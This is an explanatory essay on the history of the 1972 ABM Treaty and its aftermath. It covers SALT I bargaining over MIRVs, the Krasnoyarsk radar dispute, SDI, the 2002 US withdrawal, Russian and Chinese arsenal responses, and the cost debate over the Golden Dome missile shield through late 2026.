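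### Checking compliance and leaving the treaty

Under the treaty, each side would check the other's compliance with its own satellites and sensors, known as national technical means, rather than with inspectors. Each promised not to interfere with the other's satellites and sensors or deliberately hide things from them. This worked because most of the limits applied to large objects in fixed places. For example, a satellite can photograph a radar and show which way it faces.

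The two governments set up a Standing Consultative Commission for questions that photographs could not settle. Either side could raise a doubt there, and the other could volunteer information. According to an official American account, reprinted in Fredsakademiet's *Treaty Between the United States of America and the Union of Soviet Socialist Republics*, whenever the United States raised a concern in the early years, the Soviet Union either stopped the activity or gave information that eased the concern.

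The treaty had no end date, but either side could withdraw on six months' notice if "extraordinary events" had jeopardized its supreme interests. Shortly before the signing, Gerard Smith, the chief American negotiator, warned that the United States might have grounds to withdraw if the two sides did not agree on more complete limits on offensive weapons within five years. They reached no such agreement in that time, but the United States stayed in the treaty. At a review in 1977, both governments said the treaty was working well.

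### Why both governments signed

Soviet leaders seem to have lost confidence in their own missile defenses. CIA analysts reported in August 1970 that the Soviets had cut back their plans for defending Moscow, probably because they saw that a determined attack could saturate or exhaust the defense. The Soviets also wanted to avoid an expensive race in defenses, which could have made the race in ICBMs worse. Most of this evidence comes from American officials, but Timerbaev's memories of the Soviet Foreign Ministry are consistent with it.

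The Nixon administration wanted 12 Safeguard sites but had trouble getting money for two. In August 1969 the Senate split evenly over the program, and Vice President Spiro Agnew broke the tie in its favor. Opponents did not want an arms race, distrusted the military-industrial complex and doubted that the system would work. So Congress would probably never have paid for the nationwide defense that the United States gave up in 1972.

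Nixon and Kissinger kept asking Congress to fund missile defenses partly because they wanted something to trade for limits on Soviet offensive missiles. Kissinger admitted privately that he had "no military rationale" for the sites meant to protect ICBMs. In April 1970 the American delegation offered to limit each side to defending its capital. Burr thinks Kissinger may have expected the Soviets to refuse, which would have helped the administration persuade Congress to fund more Safeguard sites. The Soviets showed interest almost at once. Defense Secretary Melvin Laird then worried that word of their interest would leak, because Congress was unlikely to pay for a large system if Moscow was willing to accept a tiny one.

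In 1970 the Soviets also offered to sign a separate agreement on missile defenses. Kissinger refused because he thought it would leave the United States with no way to restrain the Soviet missile buildup. In May 1971 the two governments announced a compromise under which some limits on offensive weapons would accompany a separate ABM agreement. The bargaining chip therefore helped the United States win a concession, since Dobrynin, the Soviet ambassador, had insisted until that April on settling defenses first.

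But the administration also passed up a simpler deal, a complete ban on missile defenses. Smith wanted to propose one, and in July 1971 his Soviet counterpart, Vladimir Semenov, asked about it. Nixon refused to reopen the question, although Kissinger's scientific advisers had called a complete ban the cheapest and most stable choice.

American leaders seem to have accepted mutual vulnerability mainly because they could not find an affordable way out of it. In June 1972 Kissinger told senators that it would be extremely dangerous for either side to build a defense that could blunt the other's retaliation. But three years earlier he had advised Nixon that a ban on missile defenses was "probably not in our interest", because it would help the Soviets retaliate after an American first strike. He doubted that a president who expected heavier retaliation would be as firm in a crisis. Kissinger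 may have changed his mind by 1972, or he may have been telling the senators what they wanted to hear.

### How the MIRV ban failed

A ban on MIRVs was practical only until one side had tested the weapon enough to trust it. Before then, radars and satellites could verify a ban on flight tests. Afterward, the only reliable check was to have inspectors look at the missiles, because satellites could not see how many warheads were under the nose cone of a missile in its silo. The Soviet Union would not allow such inspections.

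The United States began testing multiple warheads (MIRVs) in August 1968, the month the Soviet Union invaded Czechoslovakia. The invasion stopped the first arms talks from opening that autumn. Raymond Garthoff, an American official who worked on SALT, believes President Johnson would have been ready to propose a ban on both MIRVs and missile defenses at those talks.

By June 1969, the Minuteman had flown seven times with MIRVs (Kieninger 2016, *Diverting the Arms Race into the Permitted Channels*). The Pentagon planned 21 more flights over the next year. Edward Brooke, a Republican senator from Massachusetts, had already urged Nixon to propose that both sides stop testing. Kissinger told Nixon that making this proposal would limit his options.

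Smith, who also ran the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, had a broader plan called "Stop Where We Are". Both sides would stop adding ICBM launchers and give up MIRVs, mobile ICBMs and further missile defenses. His agency expected that the Soviet Union could put eight warheads on each of its large SS-9 missiles by 1978. Four hundred SS-9s would then carry 3,200 warheads, about three for every American ICBM. Laird briefly agreed that a ban was in the American interest, and two of Kissinger's staff came to support Smith's plan. Nixon would not let Smith propose it to Moscow, so nobody knows whether the Soviets would have accepted.

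The opening talks in Helsinki in late 1969 ended without either delegation raising MIRVs. The following spring, the Senate voted 72 to 6 for a resolution by Senator Brooke that called for an immediate halt to deploying offensive and defensive strategic weapons. Under this pressure, the administration proposed a MIRV ban in April 1970, and the Soviets made their own proposal.

| | American proposal | Soviet proposal |
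|---|---|---|
| Flight tests | Banned | Allowed |
| Production | Allowed | Banned |
| Deployment | Banned | Banned |
| On-site inspection | Required | Refused |

Each side proposed terms that protected what it most needed. The United States had nearly finished testing, so under its own proposal it could have stockpiled MIRVs and deployed them quickly if the agreement collapsed. The Soviet Union had not tested any, and its proposal would have let it catch up. Satellites could not have verified the production ban it proposed. Smith later wrote that cynics might suspect the two sides of secretly cooperating to keep MIRVs while appearing to oppose them.

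There is good evidence that the White House wanted its proposal to fail. In an October 1969 phone call, Nixon described MIRVs as the only issue on which "we really want to hold the line". Kissinger wrote in his memoirs that the proposal would give the administration a "positive public posture". The proposal also came with other conditions that the Soviets were very unlikely to accept. Michael Krepon, a co-founder of the Stimson Center, lists them in Arms Control Wonk's *MIRVs and Remorse, Sort Of* (2009), including inspections of Soviet anti-aircraft missiles and the dismantling of early-warning radars. Dobrynin recalled Kissinger joking that the Soviets were very smart to suggest banning something that the Americans had and they didn't.

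The White House notes *Special SALT BriefNotes MAY 1972* (1972) blamed Moscow for refusing inspections and trying to ban activities that nobody could check. The Soviets were partly to blame, since they had their own MIRV program and did not propose a complete ban on testing, production and deployment, which would have treated both sides equally. William Hyland, a Kissinger aide, called the American refusal to ban MIRVs the key decision of SALT I. But he doubted that Nixon could have imposed both a MIRV ban and tight limits on missile defense on the Pentagon, and then persuaded the Soviets as well.

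### Was verification the real obstacle?

The Pentagon's research director, John Foster, argued that even a test ban might come too late. The Soviets had tested an SS-9 with three warheads, and he thought they might turn it into a true MIRV by testing on the ground. But the three warheads had no independent guidance, and a Soviet commander who relied on ground tests would have had to trust a system that had never steered warheads to separate targets in flight. John McCloy, who chaired a committee advising the president on arms control, and Kissinger's science advisers thought American intelligence could safely monitor a ban without inspectors.

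In Arms Control Wonk's *Retrospectives on MIRVing in the First Nuclear Age* (2016), Krepon agrees that verification was not the decisive problem. He thinks the main reasons were the Soviet buildup and the American wish to target Soviet weapons. Moscow was adding 200 to 300 missiles a year, and Congress did not want to pay for more American ones. MIRVs were the cheapest way to keep up. This is a reasonable argument against banning MIRVs alone, but not against Smith's plan, which would also have stopped the Soviet buildup.

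Kieninger argues that Nixon and Kissinger wanted to regain nuclear superiority and relied on American technology because they could not afford to do it with more missiles. "We are not gonna freeze ourselves," Nixon told the Joint Chiefs in 1971. Cameron describes similar behavior in the later START talks, where each government promoted the limits that suited it. If this is right, American leaders preferred a race in MIRVs to a ban, and no inspection system would have changed their minds. They had less reason to resist a limit on missile defenses because they did not expect to win that race.

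Since the official reason for MIRVs was to overwhelm Soviet missile defenses, a small Soviet defense was useful to the Pentagon. Deputy Defense Secretary David Packard wrote in July 1970 that it would be easier to justify MIRVs to Congress if the Soviets had a system around Moscow.

After the ABM Treaty limited that system to 100 interceptors, the United States kept deploying MIRVs. Defense Secretary James Schlesinger told senators in March 1974, speaking of MIRVs, that "We would not deploy it in the absence of ABM", although the first MIRVed Minutemen had been in their silos for almost four years. Krepon's *Why MIRV?* quotes more candid testimony from 1969, in which Wohlstetter said that unguided multiple warheads were the answer to missile defenses and that MIRVs were meant to hit many separate targets.

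### Kissinger's regret

Kissinger was alarmed by the prospect of Soviet MIRVs before the Soviet Union began testing them in the summer of 1973. In March he told an American negotiator that matching the Soviets would not help, since equal numbers of MIRVs would make it "a first strike world again." In May he asked Brezhnev not to test MIRVs on land-based missiles, though the United States already had them on its own. Kissinger privately called this position "so cynical that I'm embarrassed to put it forward." Brezhnev refused the request.

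At Vladivostok in November 1974, Brezhnev and President Ford agreed in outline that each side could have up to 1,320 missiles with multiple warheads (MIRVs). Soon afterward Kissinger told reporters he wished he had "thought through the implications of a MIRVed world more thoughtfully" a few years earlier. In 1979 he told the Senate that both countries would have been better off if they could have avoided MIRVs.

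Krepon thinks the regret was not candid, because Kissinger and the other main participants had known what would happen. In July 1970 Kissinger sent Nixon a memo about how vulnerable American ICBMs would become once the Soviets had MIRVs too. That memo is hard to reconcile with the claim that he had not thought it through.

He does seem to have been wrong about how long the American lead in warheads would be useful. In June 1972 he assured senators that the United States would keep that lead throughout the five-year agreement, even if the Soviets deployed MIRVs. He and Nixon misjudged how fast the Soviet program would move, Kieninger argues. They wanted to keep the lead, although it was also the best thing they had to trade.

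### What the launcher limits left open

The Interim Agreement barred both sides from starting to build new fixed ICBM launchers after July 1, 1972. The United States had 1,054, and the Soviet Union had about 1,618, including those under construction, according to the Aerospace Corporation (2021). The agreement also capped submarine missile launchers at 710 for the United States and 950 for the Soviet Union. To build up to those ceilings, each side had to retire older launchers. Each side could check most of this fairly easily by satellite.

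The agreement covered only launchers, not bombers or the accuracy of missiles, and it let both sides modernize. Haig's figure of 5,900 warheads on 1,710 American missiles works out to about three and a half per missile, and the agreement did not stop either side from raising that number.

The agreement also left mobile ICBMs unresolved. The United States announced that it would consider them inconsistent with the agreement's aims, but the Soviet Union had not accepted a ban.

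The two sides also failed to define a "heavy" missile. The Federation of American Scientists' *Interim Agreement* (1972) records an understanding that silo dimensions could grow by no more than 10 to 15 percent. Making a silo 15 percent wider and 15 percent deeper would still increase its volume by about half, leaving room for a larger missile that could carry more warheads.

Smith had predicted the result in 1969, warning that leaving some weapons out of a deal would "divert the arms race into the permitted channels." The ABM Treaty's preamble said that limiting defenses would help curb the race in offensive arms. The treaty may have removed one reason to build more warheads, but the superpowers had others, and their arsenals kept growing.

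### The radar at Krasnoyarsk

In July 1983 the United States detected a large phased-array radar under construction near Krasnoyarsk in Siberia. The U.S. representative on the Standing Consultative Commission told his Soviet counterpart that the radar violated the treaty. The Soviets replied that it was for tracking objects in space.

The radar's location made that hard to believe. It stood more than 700 kilometers from the nearest border and faced northeast across some 4,600 kilometers of Soviet territory. The treaty allowed new early-warning radars only on the edge of the country, facing outward. The State Department's *National Security Decision Directive 313*, a set of American instructions from 1988, adds that the radar was designed to watch the horizon, where missiles would appear. It also filled a major gap in Soviet warning coverage. It would have been a poor space tracker because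 it could rarely follow satellites in the higher orbits, and the Soviets had better radars for that job.

American officials agreed that the radar violated the treaty but disagreed about how much it mattered. Richard Perle at the Pentagon said such radars were the foundation of any territorial defense. In the New York Times' *C.I.A. Says New Radar in Siberia Is 'Potentially Quite Vulnerable'* (1986), CIA officials described the radar as useful mainly for early warning, although it could also supply data to a missile defense.

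The Soviet government knew that the American complaint was correct. In December 1986 Vitaly Kataev, the Party adviser whose papers Podvig used, wrote in an internal note that the radar contradicted the treaty because it faced inward. George Washington University has published the note. Moscow still kept to its story for almost three more years, and for a time it demanded that the United States first take down its radars at Thule in Greenland and Fylingdales in England.

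Soviet crews stopped construction in October 1987, and in July 1988 Moscow offered to dismantle the radar while still denying a violation. Later that summer, a review meeting in Geneva ended without agreement. The Los Angeles Times' *Soviet Radar Imperils ABM Pact, U.S. Says* reported that the United States had declared new nuclear arms agreements "impossible" until the radar was gone.

In September 1989 the Soviet foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, told Secretary of State James Baker that the radar was for early warning. The Soviets had put it in Siberia for convenience and to save money. The next month he publicly called it an "open violation" of the treaty, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Soviets Admit Radar Station Violated Pact*. Demolition began in 1990.

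The radar rules worked as the negotiators had hoped, since the United States found the violation years before the radar could operate. The dispute lasted so long partly because the rules made an exception for radars used to track objects in space, and a photograph could not show what a radar was for. The Commission could not settle the dispute. The Soviets gave way when Gorbachev wanted a treaty reducing long-range nuclear weapons and the United States would not sign one while the radar stood.

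### The Strategic Defense Initiative

In March 1983, four months before the United States detected the radar, President Reagan announced the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), a research program to develop defenses against long-range missiles. Some of the proposed weapons, including lasers, would be based in space. The treaty permitted research, but Article V banned developing, testing or deploying space-based systems.

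In the mid-1980s, administration lawyers argued that the ban did not cover new technologies. Their "broad interpretation" relied on two passages. Article II defined an ABM system as "currently consisting of" interceptors, launchers and radars, and the lawyers took this to mean the technology of 1972. A separate agreed statement provided that if systems based on "other physical principles" appeared, the two sides would discuss specific limits on them. The lawyers reasoned that this statement would have been unnecessary if the treaty already banned such systems. They concluded that the United States could develop and test lasers in space, but could not deploy them without further talks.

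Supporters of the traditional, or "narrow", interpretation, by contrast, took "currently" to mean that the list in Article II was only an example, and that Article V applied to space-based systems of every kind. The agreed statement still had a purpose. Article V did not ban research and testing on fixed, land-based lasers, but the statement ensured that neither side could deploy them without amending the treaty.

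The narrow reading seems stronger. The stated purpose at the start of the statement is to ensure that neither side deploys systems beyond the permitted areas, so it would be odd to use it to loosen the treaty. Under the broad reading, either side could have tested nearly every part of a nationwide defense before the other had any right to object. Americans who had negotiated SALT I rejected the broad reading, and their criticism did it a lot of damage. The first Bush administration kept it as official policy, but the Clinton administration returned to the narrow reading.

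Podvig's *Did Star Wars Help End the Cold War?* describes the first Soviet reaction to SDI as "resolutely negative", and historians still argue over how much the program influenced Soviet policy. Meanwhile, the Krasnoyarsk radar helped the administration argue that the United States needed missile defenses of its own, because it was a real Soviet violation that officials could point to.

The administration had also turned against the idea behind the treaty. Under the 1988 instructions, American delegates were to demand Soviet compliance but reject any wording that described mutual vulnerability as "a workable long-term security solution." Even so, neither country deployed a nationwide missile defense before the United States withdrew from the treaty in 2002.

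## What has happened since the ABM Treaty ended?

The United States left the ABM Treaty in June 2002. The treaty's supporters had argued that if one nuclear power built a nationwide shield, the other would add offensive weapons to get through it. When President Bush announced the withdrawal, the Nuclear Age Peace Foundation's *Withdrawal from the ABM Treaty Threatens US and International Security* warned that it might provoke arms races, including one in space. Paul Wolfowitz, the deputy secretary of defense, expressed "full confidence" that the withdrawal would not cause an arms race with Russia, in an article reprinted in the Acronym Institute's *US Withdrawal from ABM Treaty/Russia Withdrawal from START II, June 13/14* (2002).

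For about 15 years Wolfowitz seemed to be right, as Russia and the United States both cut their deployed warheads. But by late 2026 Russia had developed several weapons to evade missile defenses, China had about three times as many warheads as in 2020, and no treaty limited anyone's long-range nuclear forces.

### Why the United States withdrew

Bush announced the U.S. withdrawal from the treaty three months after the attacks of September 11, 2001. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Withdrawal From the ABM Treaty* reprints his remarks and the formal notice to Russia. He said the hostility behind the treaty had ended with the Soviet Union, and the greatest threats to the United States and Russia now came from terrorists and "rogue states". In the notice, the United States invoked the treaty's "extraordinary events" clause, citing the spread of weapons of mass destruction and long-range missiles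 to other states and groups.

Rather than claim that a shield against Russia had become a good idea, Bush claimed that Russia was no longer the rival that mattered and that the treaty prevented a defense against countries such as North Korea.

Senator Jack Reed replied that the technologies the treaty prohibited were still years away, and that terrorists were more likely to use planes or ships than long-range missiles. His argument about timing was good. *U.S. Withdraws From ABM Treaty; Global Response Muted* (Boese 2002) reports that the treaty would even have allowed the new interceptor site at Fort Greely, Alaska, if the Pentagon had built it only for testing. But the Pentagon wanted to be able to use those interceptors in an emergency, and the treaty would eventually have prevented that.

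### Russia's first response

President Putin called the withdrawal a mistake but said it did not threaten Russia, which he said had long been able to overcome missile defenses. His statement, attached to Lavrov's *Letter dated 13 December 2001 from the Permanent Representative* (2001), also proposed a binding limit of 1,500 to 2,200 warheads on each side. The White House welcomed his assurance in its *Response to Russian Statement on U.S. ABM Treaty Withdrawal* (2001). When the withdrawal took effect, the Russian defense minister called American defenses "virtual" and saw no need for an immediate response.

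Three weeks before the ABM Treaty ended, Bush and Putin signed a treaty limiting each country to fewer than 2,200 deployed strategic warheads by the end of 2012. New START later lowered the limit to 1,550. Any prediction that Russia would quickly add warheads was wrong.

Russia abandoned START II the day after the United States withdrew from the ABM Treaty. START II, which the two countries signed in 1993, would have limited each to 3,500 deployed strategic warheads and banned MIRVs on land-based missiles, where they gave an attacker the greatest advantage.

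Boese (2002), in *Russia Declares Itself No Longer Bound by START II*, called the Russian announcement more symbolic than substantive because START II had never taken effect. Russia had ratified it in 2000 only on condition that the United States approve a package of agreements related to the ABM Treaty, which the United States never did. START II was already in serious trouble when the American withdrawal from the ABM Treaty ended it, since many Russian politicians disliked it. Russia kept a larger share of its warheads on MIRVed ICBMs than the United States did, and it would have had to replace them with many expensive single-warhead missiles to stay level.

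The Bush administration did not try to save the MIRV ban. A State Department spokesman said the president was "not terribly concerned" about how Russia deployed its warheads. The United States nevertheless gave up MIRVs on land without a treaty, retiring its last ten-warhead MX in 2005 and reducing every Minuteman III to one warhead by 2014. Russia kept its SS-18s and in 2010 began deploying the Yars, a mobile or silo-based missile with several warheads.

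### Forty-four interceptors

The Pentagon put its first interceptors in Alaska in 2004. By the end of 2017 it had 44 in Alaska and California, and NY1 (2025) reported the same number in January 2025. The ABM Treaty had allowed 100, but the system would still have violated it because of where the interceptors were and because they were meant to defend the whole country.

If crews fire four interceptors at each incoming warhead to be reasonably sure of hitting it, 44 interceptors can stop 11 warheads, less than 1 percent of the 1,550 that New START allowed Russia. Even if an American first strike had destroyed four-fifths of the Russian force, the interceptors would stop less than 4 percent of the rest. In 2002, by contrast, China had only about 20 missiles that could reach most of the United States, and an equally successful first strike would have left it with about four.

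These calculations assume that the interceptors work. Frederick Lamb, a physicist at the University of Illinois, and Laura Grego, of the Union of Concerned Scientists, doubt it. In *Golden Dome Is Technologically and Financially Infeasible* (2026), they write that the United States has spent more than $500 billion on missile defense over seven decades. No system has yet demonstrated that it could stop even one warhead under the conditions of a real nuclear attack.

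The United States never built the large missile defense that the treaty was meant to prevent, so the years since 2002 are a weak test of the case for the treaty. They are a better test of how rivals respond to a small defense that might grow.

### The weapons Putin announced in 2018

On March 1, 2018, Putin presented new weapons to the Russian parliament and said that Russia was developing them in response to the American withdrawal from the treaty. Four were nuclear weapons with intercontinental range.

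| Weapon | What it is | How it could get past a defense | Record through 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avangard | A glider that an ICBM accelerates and releases | It maneuvers through the upper atmosphere, too low for interceptors that hit warheads in space. | In service since December 2019, on about a dozen old SS-19 missiles |
| Sarmat | A very large ICBM, meant to replace the SS-18 | It can carry many warheads and decoys, and could approach over the South Pole, away from Alaska. | First successful full flight in April 2022. A test in September 2024 apparently wrecked the launch site. |
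| Burevestnik | A nuclear-powered cruise missile | It flies low and could take a long route around defenses. | Russia reported a flight of 14,000 kilometers in October 2025. |
| Poseidon | A nuclear-powered underwater drone | It travels under water, where missile defenses cannot reach it. | Putin announced a test in October 2025. |

In *We Might Regret Golden Dome's Greatest Ambition*, Facini and Stewart (2025) described two Russian demonstrations in autumn 2025 as "weapons pageantry". That seems fair for the Burevestnik and the Poseidon, which had not entered regular service more than seven years after Putin's speech. Russia has deployed the Avangard, but on only a small fraction of its roughly 300 ICBMs.

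### Did missile defense cause the Russian weapons?

The designs of Russia's new weapons are the best evidence that Russia built them in response to American missile defenses. A glider, or a missile that can fly over the South Pole, offers little advantage over an ordinary warhead unless its owner is worried about defenses. Russia also had more reason to worry by 2018 than in 2002, because the United States had added interceptors in Alaska and opened a missile defense site in Romania. The Romanian site could not stop Russian ICBMs, but Russian officials said they feared what it might become.

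Putin's statements are weaker evidence. In 2001 he said Russia could already overcome American defenses, and 44 interceptors did not change that. He also gave the 2018 speech less than three weeks before a presidential election, and showed an animation of warheads falling toward what looked like Florida. The new weapons let him present Russia as a power the United States could not ignore, whether or not they made Russia more secure.

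Some of the projects began before the American withdrawal. Soviet engineers started work on a glider like the Avangard in the 1980s, in response to Reagan's Strategic Defense Initiative. The end of the treaty therefore did not create the program, but the program's history still supports the view that missile defenses provoke countermeasures. It also suggests that a treaty may not stop a rival from preparing for the treaty's collapse.

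A more ordinary explanation for the Sarmat is that it replaces the SS-18, a Soviet-era missile built by a Ukrainian company that helped maintain it until Russia seized Crimea in 2014. Russia would have needed a new heavy missile, or a different kind of force, even if the United States had no interceptors.

American offensive weapons probably mattered too. Russia could tolerate more interceptors if it were less worried that accurate nuclear and conventional weapons would destroy its missiles before Russia could launch them.

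Missile defense most likely influenced the kinds of weapons Russia built more than the size of its force. The number of warheads Russia deployed fell, and it spent money on unusual ways of delivering a few of them. If the United States never builds a large missile defense system, much of that money will have bought Russia very little.

### China's larger arsenal

China's warhead total barely changed for years, then rose quickly. In 2020 the Pentagon estimated that China had a little over 200 warheads. Its estimate passed 500 in 2023 and 600 in 2024, and the Pentagon expected China to have more than 1,000 by 2030. In late 2025 it reported that production had slowed and the total was still in the low 600s.

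In 2021 independent analysts studying satellite photographs found that China was building about 300 missile silos in three fields in its north and west. By late 2025 the Pentagon thought that more than 100 of the silos held missiles. China had also begun deploying MIRVs, which the Pentagon first reported on the silo-based DF-5 in 2015. The newer DF-41 can also carry several warheads.

A country with so few missiles has much more reason than Russia to fear a small shield. Suppose Chinese planners want 50 warheads to reach the United States after an American first strike that destroys four-fifths of their force. Without a shield, they need 250 warheads. If they cautiously assume that each of the 44 American interceptors will stop one warhead, 94 must survive the strike, so they need 470. If they hide their missiles well enough for half to survive, they need only 188, even with the shield.

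The figure of 50 is invented, but the example shows why it is difficult to separate the effect of missile defense from that of American counterforce. To offset the same 44 interceptors, China would need 220 more warheads if a first strike could destroy four-fifths of its force, and 88 more if it could destroy half. A small missile defense could explain a good part of China's growth from 200 warheads to 600 if Chinese planners also feared a very effective first strike. It cannot easily explain a force of 1,000 unless they expect many more interceptors.

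The timing does not fit very well with the idea that China's buildup was simply a reaction to US missile defenses. In December 2001, the month Bush announced the withdrawal, US intelligence agencies already expected China to have 75 to 100 warheads aimed mainly at the United States by 2015. The rapid growth of China's arsenal began more than 15 years after the first interceptors went into Alaska. China may have needed that long to develop the missiles and produce the material for the warheads, but its leaders may also have changed their minds about what a nuclear arsenal was for.

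Scholars weigh these possibilities differently. Hiim, Fravel and Trøan, in *The Dynamics of an Entangled Security Dilemma* (2023), drew on Chinese-language writings and found growing concern about American missile defenses, weapons that could destroy Chinese missiles, and limited American nuclear use in a war over Taiwan. Tong Zhao, in *Political Drivers of China's Changing Nuclear Policy* (2024), gave more weight to Chinese leaders' belief that a larger arsenal would make Washington accept China's rise. If Zhao is right, a limit on missile defense alone would not have stopped the build-up, though it might have made it smaller.

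### Golden Dome

On January 27, 2025, President Trump ordered the Pentagon to plan a much larger missile shield, which the government later named Golden Dome. *The Iron Dome for America* (Federal Register, 2025), the text of the order, states that since 2002 American policy had been to defend the country only against rogue states and accidental or unauthorized launches. The new shield was to stop attacks from "peer, near-peer, and rogue adversaries", which include Russia and China.

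The order calls for many interceptors in orbit to hit missiles in the boost phase, the few minutes when their rockets are still burning. It also calls for ways to defeat missiles before launch. This combination worries Russian and Chinese planners because it could let the United States strike first and then intercept the missiles that survive. The order also commits the United States to guaranteeing its own second-strike capability, which would not reassure a rival.

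The program's current plans are more modest. Arms Control Association's *Golden Dome to Defend Against Decapitation, Rogue Attacks* (2026) reported that General Michael Guetlein, who runs the program, gave the first public details on September 17, 2026. The first stage, due by 2028, will combine existing systems to defend against attacks by rogue states and against "decapitation", a surprise attack on the country's leaders. A second stage, due by 2035, will add newer technology such as directed energy.

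Protecting leaders from a surprise attack could make a war less likely because it reduces what an attacker could gain by striking first, much as defending missile silos does. The ABM Treaty allowed each side to defend its capital. But the sensors and control network for this first stage would also be useful for a nationwide shield. The treaty's negotiators worried about this problem when they banned any "base" for such a defense.

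### What would it cost?

In March 2026 Guetlein put the cost at $185 billion over ten years. Two months later, the Congressional Budget Office (CBO) estimated that a system able to do roughly what the order described would cost $1.2 trillion over 20 years.

The space interceptors account for about 60 percent of the CBO's total. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Golden Dome Could Cost $1.2 Trillion Over 20 Years, CBO Says* reported that the estimate assumed 7,800 satellites costing $22 million each and lasting five years. One set would cost about $172 billion, and the country would need four over 20 years, for a total of $686 billion before other expenses.

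Those satellites could stop only about ten ICBMs launched at nearly the same time. Each satellite circles the earth and is usually too far away to reach a missile during its boost phase, so the system needs 780 in orbit for every missile. If a rival put ten more ICBMs in the same region, the United States might need another 7,800 satellites. Even if each of those ICBMs cost $1 billion, the rival would spend $10 billion, while the United States would spend $172 billion every five years. The actual cost ratio would depend on where the missiles were and how fast they burned, but the attacker seems to have an even greater advantage than in McNamara's time.

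Guetlein told an audience in Washington that the CBO "did not estimate the architecture that we're building" and complained that the office had not asked him about it (Defense One, 2026). A CBO official later said that the Pentagon had refused its requests for briefings. Both estimates could be right, since $185 billion may buy a much smaller shield than the one Trump ordered. Guetlein also told Congress that space interceptors would not go into production if they proved unaffordable (Defense One, 2026).

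None of those interceptors is in service. By August 2026, 12 contractors had passed ground tests, and flight tests are due to start in 2027. Congress provided about $25 billion for the program in 2025, but later funding is uncertain. Trump asked for about $17 billion more through a special budget bill, which the Senate majority leader said in September was unlikely to pass. In November the Republican-led Senate appropriations committee cut the request heavily in its own draft (Lawrence, *Appropriators slash Trump's $17B Golden Dome request in draft bill*, 2026). The program's deputy director said the same week that work was continuing with money from fiscal 2026 (DefenseScoop, *CR not slowing Golden Dome progress, deputy director argues*, 2026).

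### The case for Golden Dome

Defenders of Golden Dome argue that America's rivals were already arming. CSIS's *Does the Golden Dome Create Strategic Instability or an Opportunity* points out that Moscow and Beijing had been expanding their nuclear, missile and space forces for years while criticizing the American plan as destabilizing. This is a good reply to anyone who blames Golden Dome for the silos China began building at least four years before Trump's order. But it does not show that earlier American defenses had no effect, or that a larger system would have none.

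The House Republican Policy Committee cites two Chinese tests in 2021, in which hypersonic missiles flew at least partway around the world, as evidence of the threat. But a missile that can take such a route is also well suited to avoiding interceptors in Alaska. The tests may therefore be both a response to earlier American missile defenses and a reason Americans want better ones.

Other supporters want protection only against small attacks, which a rival might use to frighten the United States out of a regional war. Lamb and Grego give some of the numbers these supporters use. A limited Russian or Chinese strike might involve a dozen missiles with 60 warheads, and an unauthorized launch by one Russian submarine could send about 100. North Korea may soon be able to launch 20 ICBMs with several warheads each. Any of these attacks would overwhelm the present 44 interceptors, and even the CBO's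 far larger system might struggle with some of them.

Ankit Panda, an American nuclear analyst, proposes defending selected places instead of the whole country. In *For homeland missile defense, think Golden Zones, not a Golden Dome* (2026), he argues that a complete shield would make nuclear war more likely, while defending chosen zones would be cheaper and less destabilizing. The effect on stability would depend largely on which zones were chosen. Defending command centers and missile fields would help the United States retaliate, but Moscow and Beijing would see a long list of defended cities as the beginning of a national shield.

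### Lamb and Grego's criticism

In *The Golden Dome Proposal is Destabilizing and Dangerous*, Lamb and Grego (2026) argue that Golden Dome would be ineffective and dangerous. They say rivals will respond to what a defense might be able to do in the future, not only to what it can do now. They expect rivals to build more warheads, decoys and gliders, along with weapons for attacking American satellites. They think this would "almost certainly" increase the nuclear threat even if the shield never worked.

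They also object to boost-phase interception. A satellite would have to fire within minutes of a launch, leaving a person hardly any time to decide whether the launch is an attack. They fear this would make crises faster, more automated and more prone to mistakes. A rival planning to use its missiles would also want to destroy the satellites first, and the United States might see an attack on the satellites as the start of a nuclear war.

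The American response to suspected Soviet defenses in the 1960s supports the claim about how planners behave. But Russia reduced its deployed warheads for years after 2002 while the United States was building interceptors, so "almost certainly" may be too strong. Russia then had better relations with Washington, treaties limiting warheads on both sides, and only a small shield to worry about. If Congress pays for Golden Dome, Russia would face a larger shield, with worse relations and no treaty limits.

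So far, Russia and China have responded to Golden Dome mainly with words. Chatham House's *Trump's Golden Dome plan threatens to fuel a new arms race* (2025) quotes them calling it "deeply destabilizing" and describes larger arsenals and new delivery systems as steps they could still take. Matthew Bunn, a Harvard scholar, wrote in Naked Capitalism's *Golden Dome Dangers* (2025) that Russian and Chinese experts had consistently brought up American defenses with him over decades of meetings. This makes their fear seem sincere, but it doesn't show how much they would spend because of it.

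An article in the Arms Control Association's *Golden Dome* argues that Russian and Chinese planners would be wise not to overreact, because no effective missile shield is possible soon. This is sensible advice, but planners whose missiles take ten years to build may not feel able to wait.

### The end of New START

Besides limiting warheads, New START allowed the United States and Russia no more than 700 deployed missiles and bombers each. Russia suspended its participation in 2023 but said it would respect the limits. It later offered to keep observing them for a year after the treaty ended if the United States did the same. The United States had not answered when New START expired on February 5, 2026.

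Both countries can add warheads faster than they can build missiles, because many of their missiles carry fewer warheads than they could. Lamb and Grego warned in November 2026 that Russia could do this rapidly to be sure of overwhelming a missile defense system, though no one had observed such an increase.

The United States has taken some steps in the same direction. In July 2025 Congress provided $62 million to reopen 56 missile tubes, four on each of 14 submarines, that the Navy had closed to comply with New START. Filling them all with Trident missiles carrying eight warheads each would add 448 warheads, though the Navy could choose to add far fewer.

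The Air Force's new silos are easier to mistake for an expansion of the force. Hadley (2026), in *Air Force May Buy Land for 120 New Sentinel ICBM Silos*, reported in October that the service might buy land for 120 silos for the Sentinel, the missile that will replace the Minuteman III. They are part of a plan to replace 450 old silos one for one, so they would not enlarge the force. However, the United States now keeps missiles in only about 400 silos, and the new ones would give a future president the option of filling all 450.

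### The Shenzhen declaration

On November 19, 2026, Trump, Putin and President Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen, China. In their joint statement, published as Xinhua's *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026), they reaffirmed that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought." They also said their countries would hold a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks and preventing the spread of nuclear weapons.

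Trump, Putin and Xi set no date for this dialogue. Trump had said his goal was denuclearization, but *Trump, Putin and Xi end historic nuclear summit with no major deal* (Lotz, 2026) reported that the leaders had agreed on no reductions and no timetable for negotiating any. Putin acknowledged afterward that the declaration was not ambitious and that nobody would be forced to comply with it.

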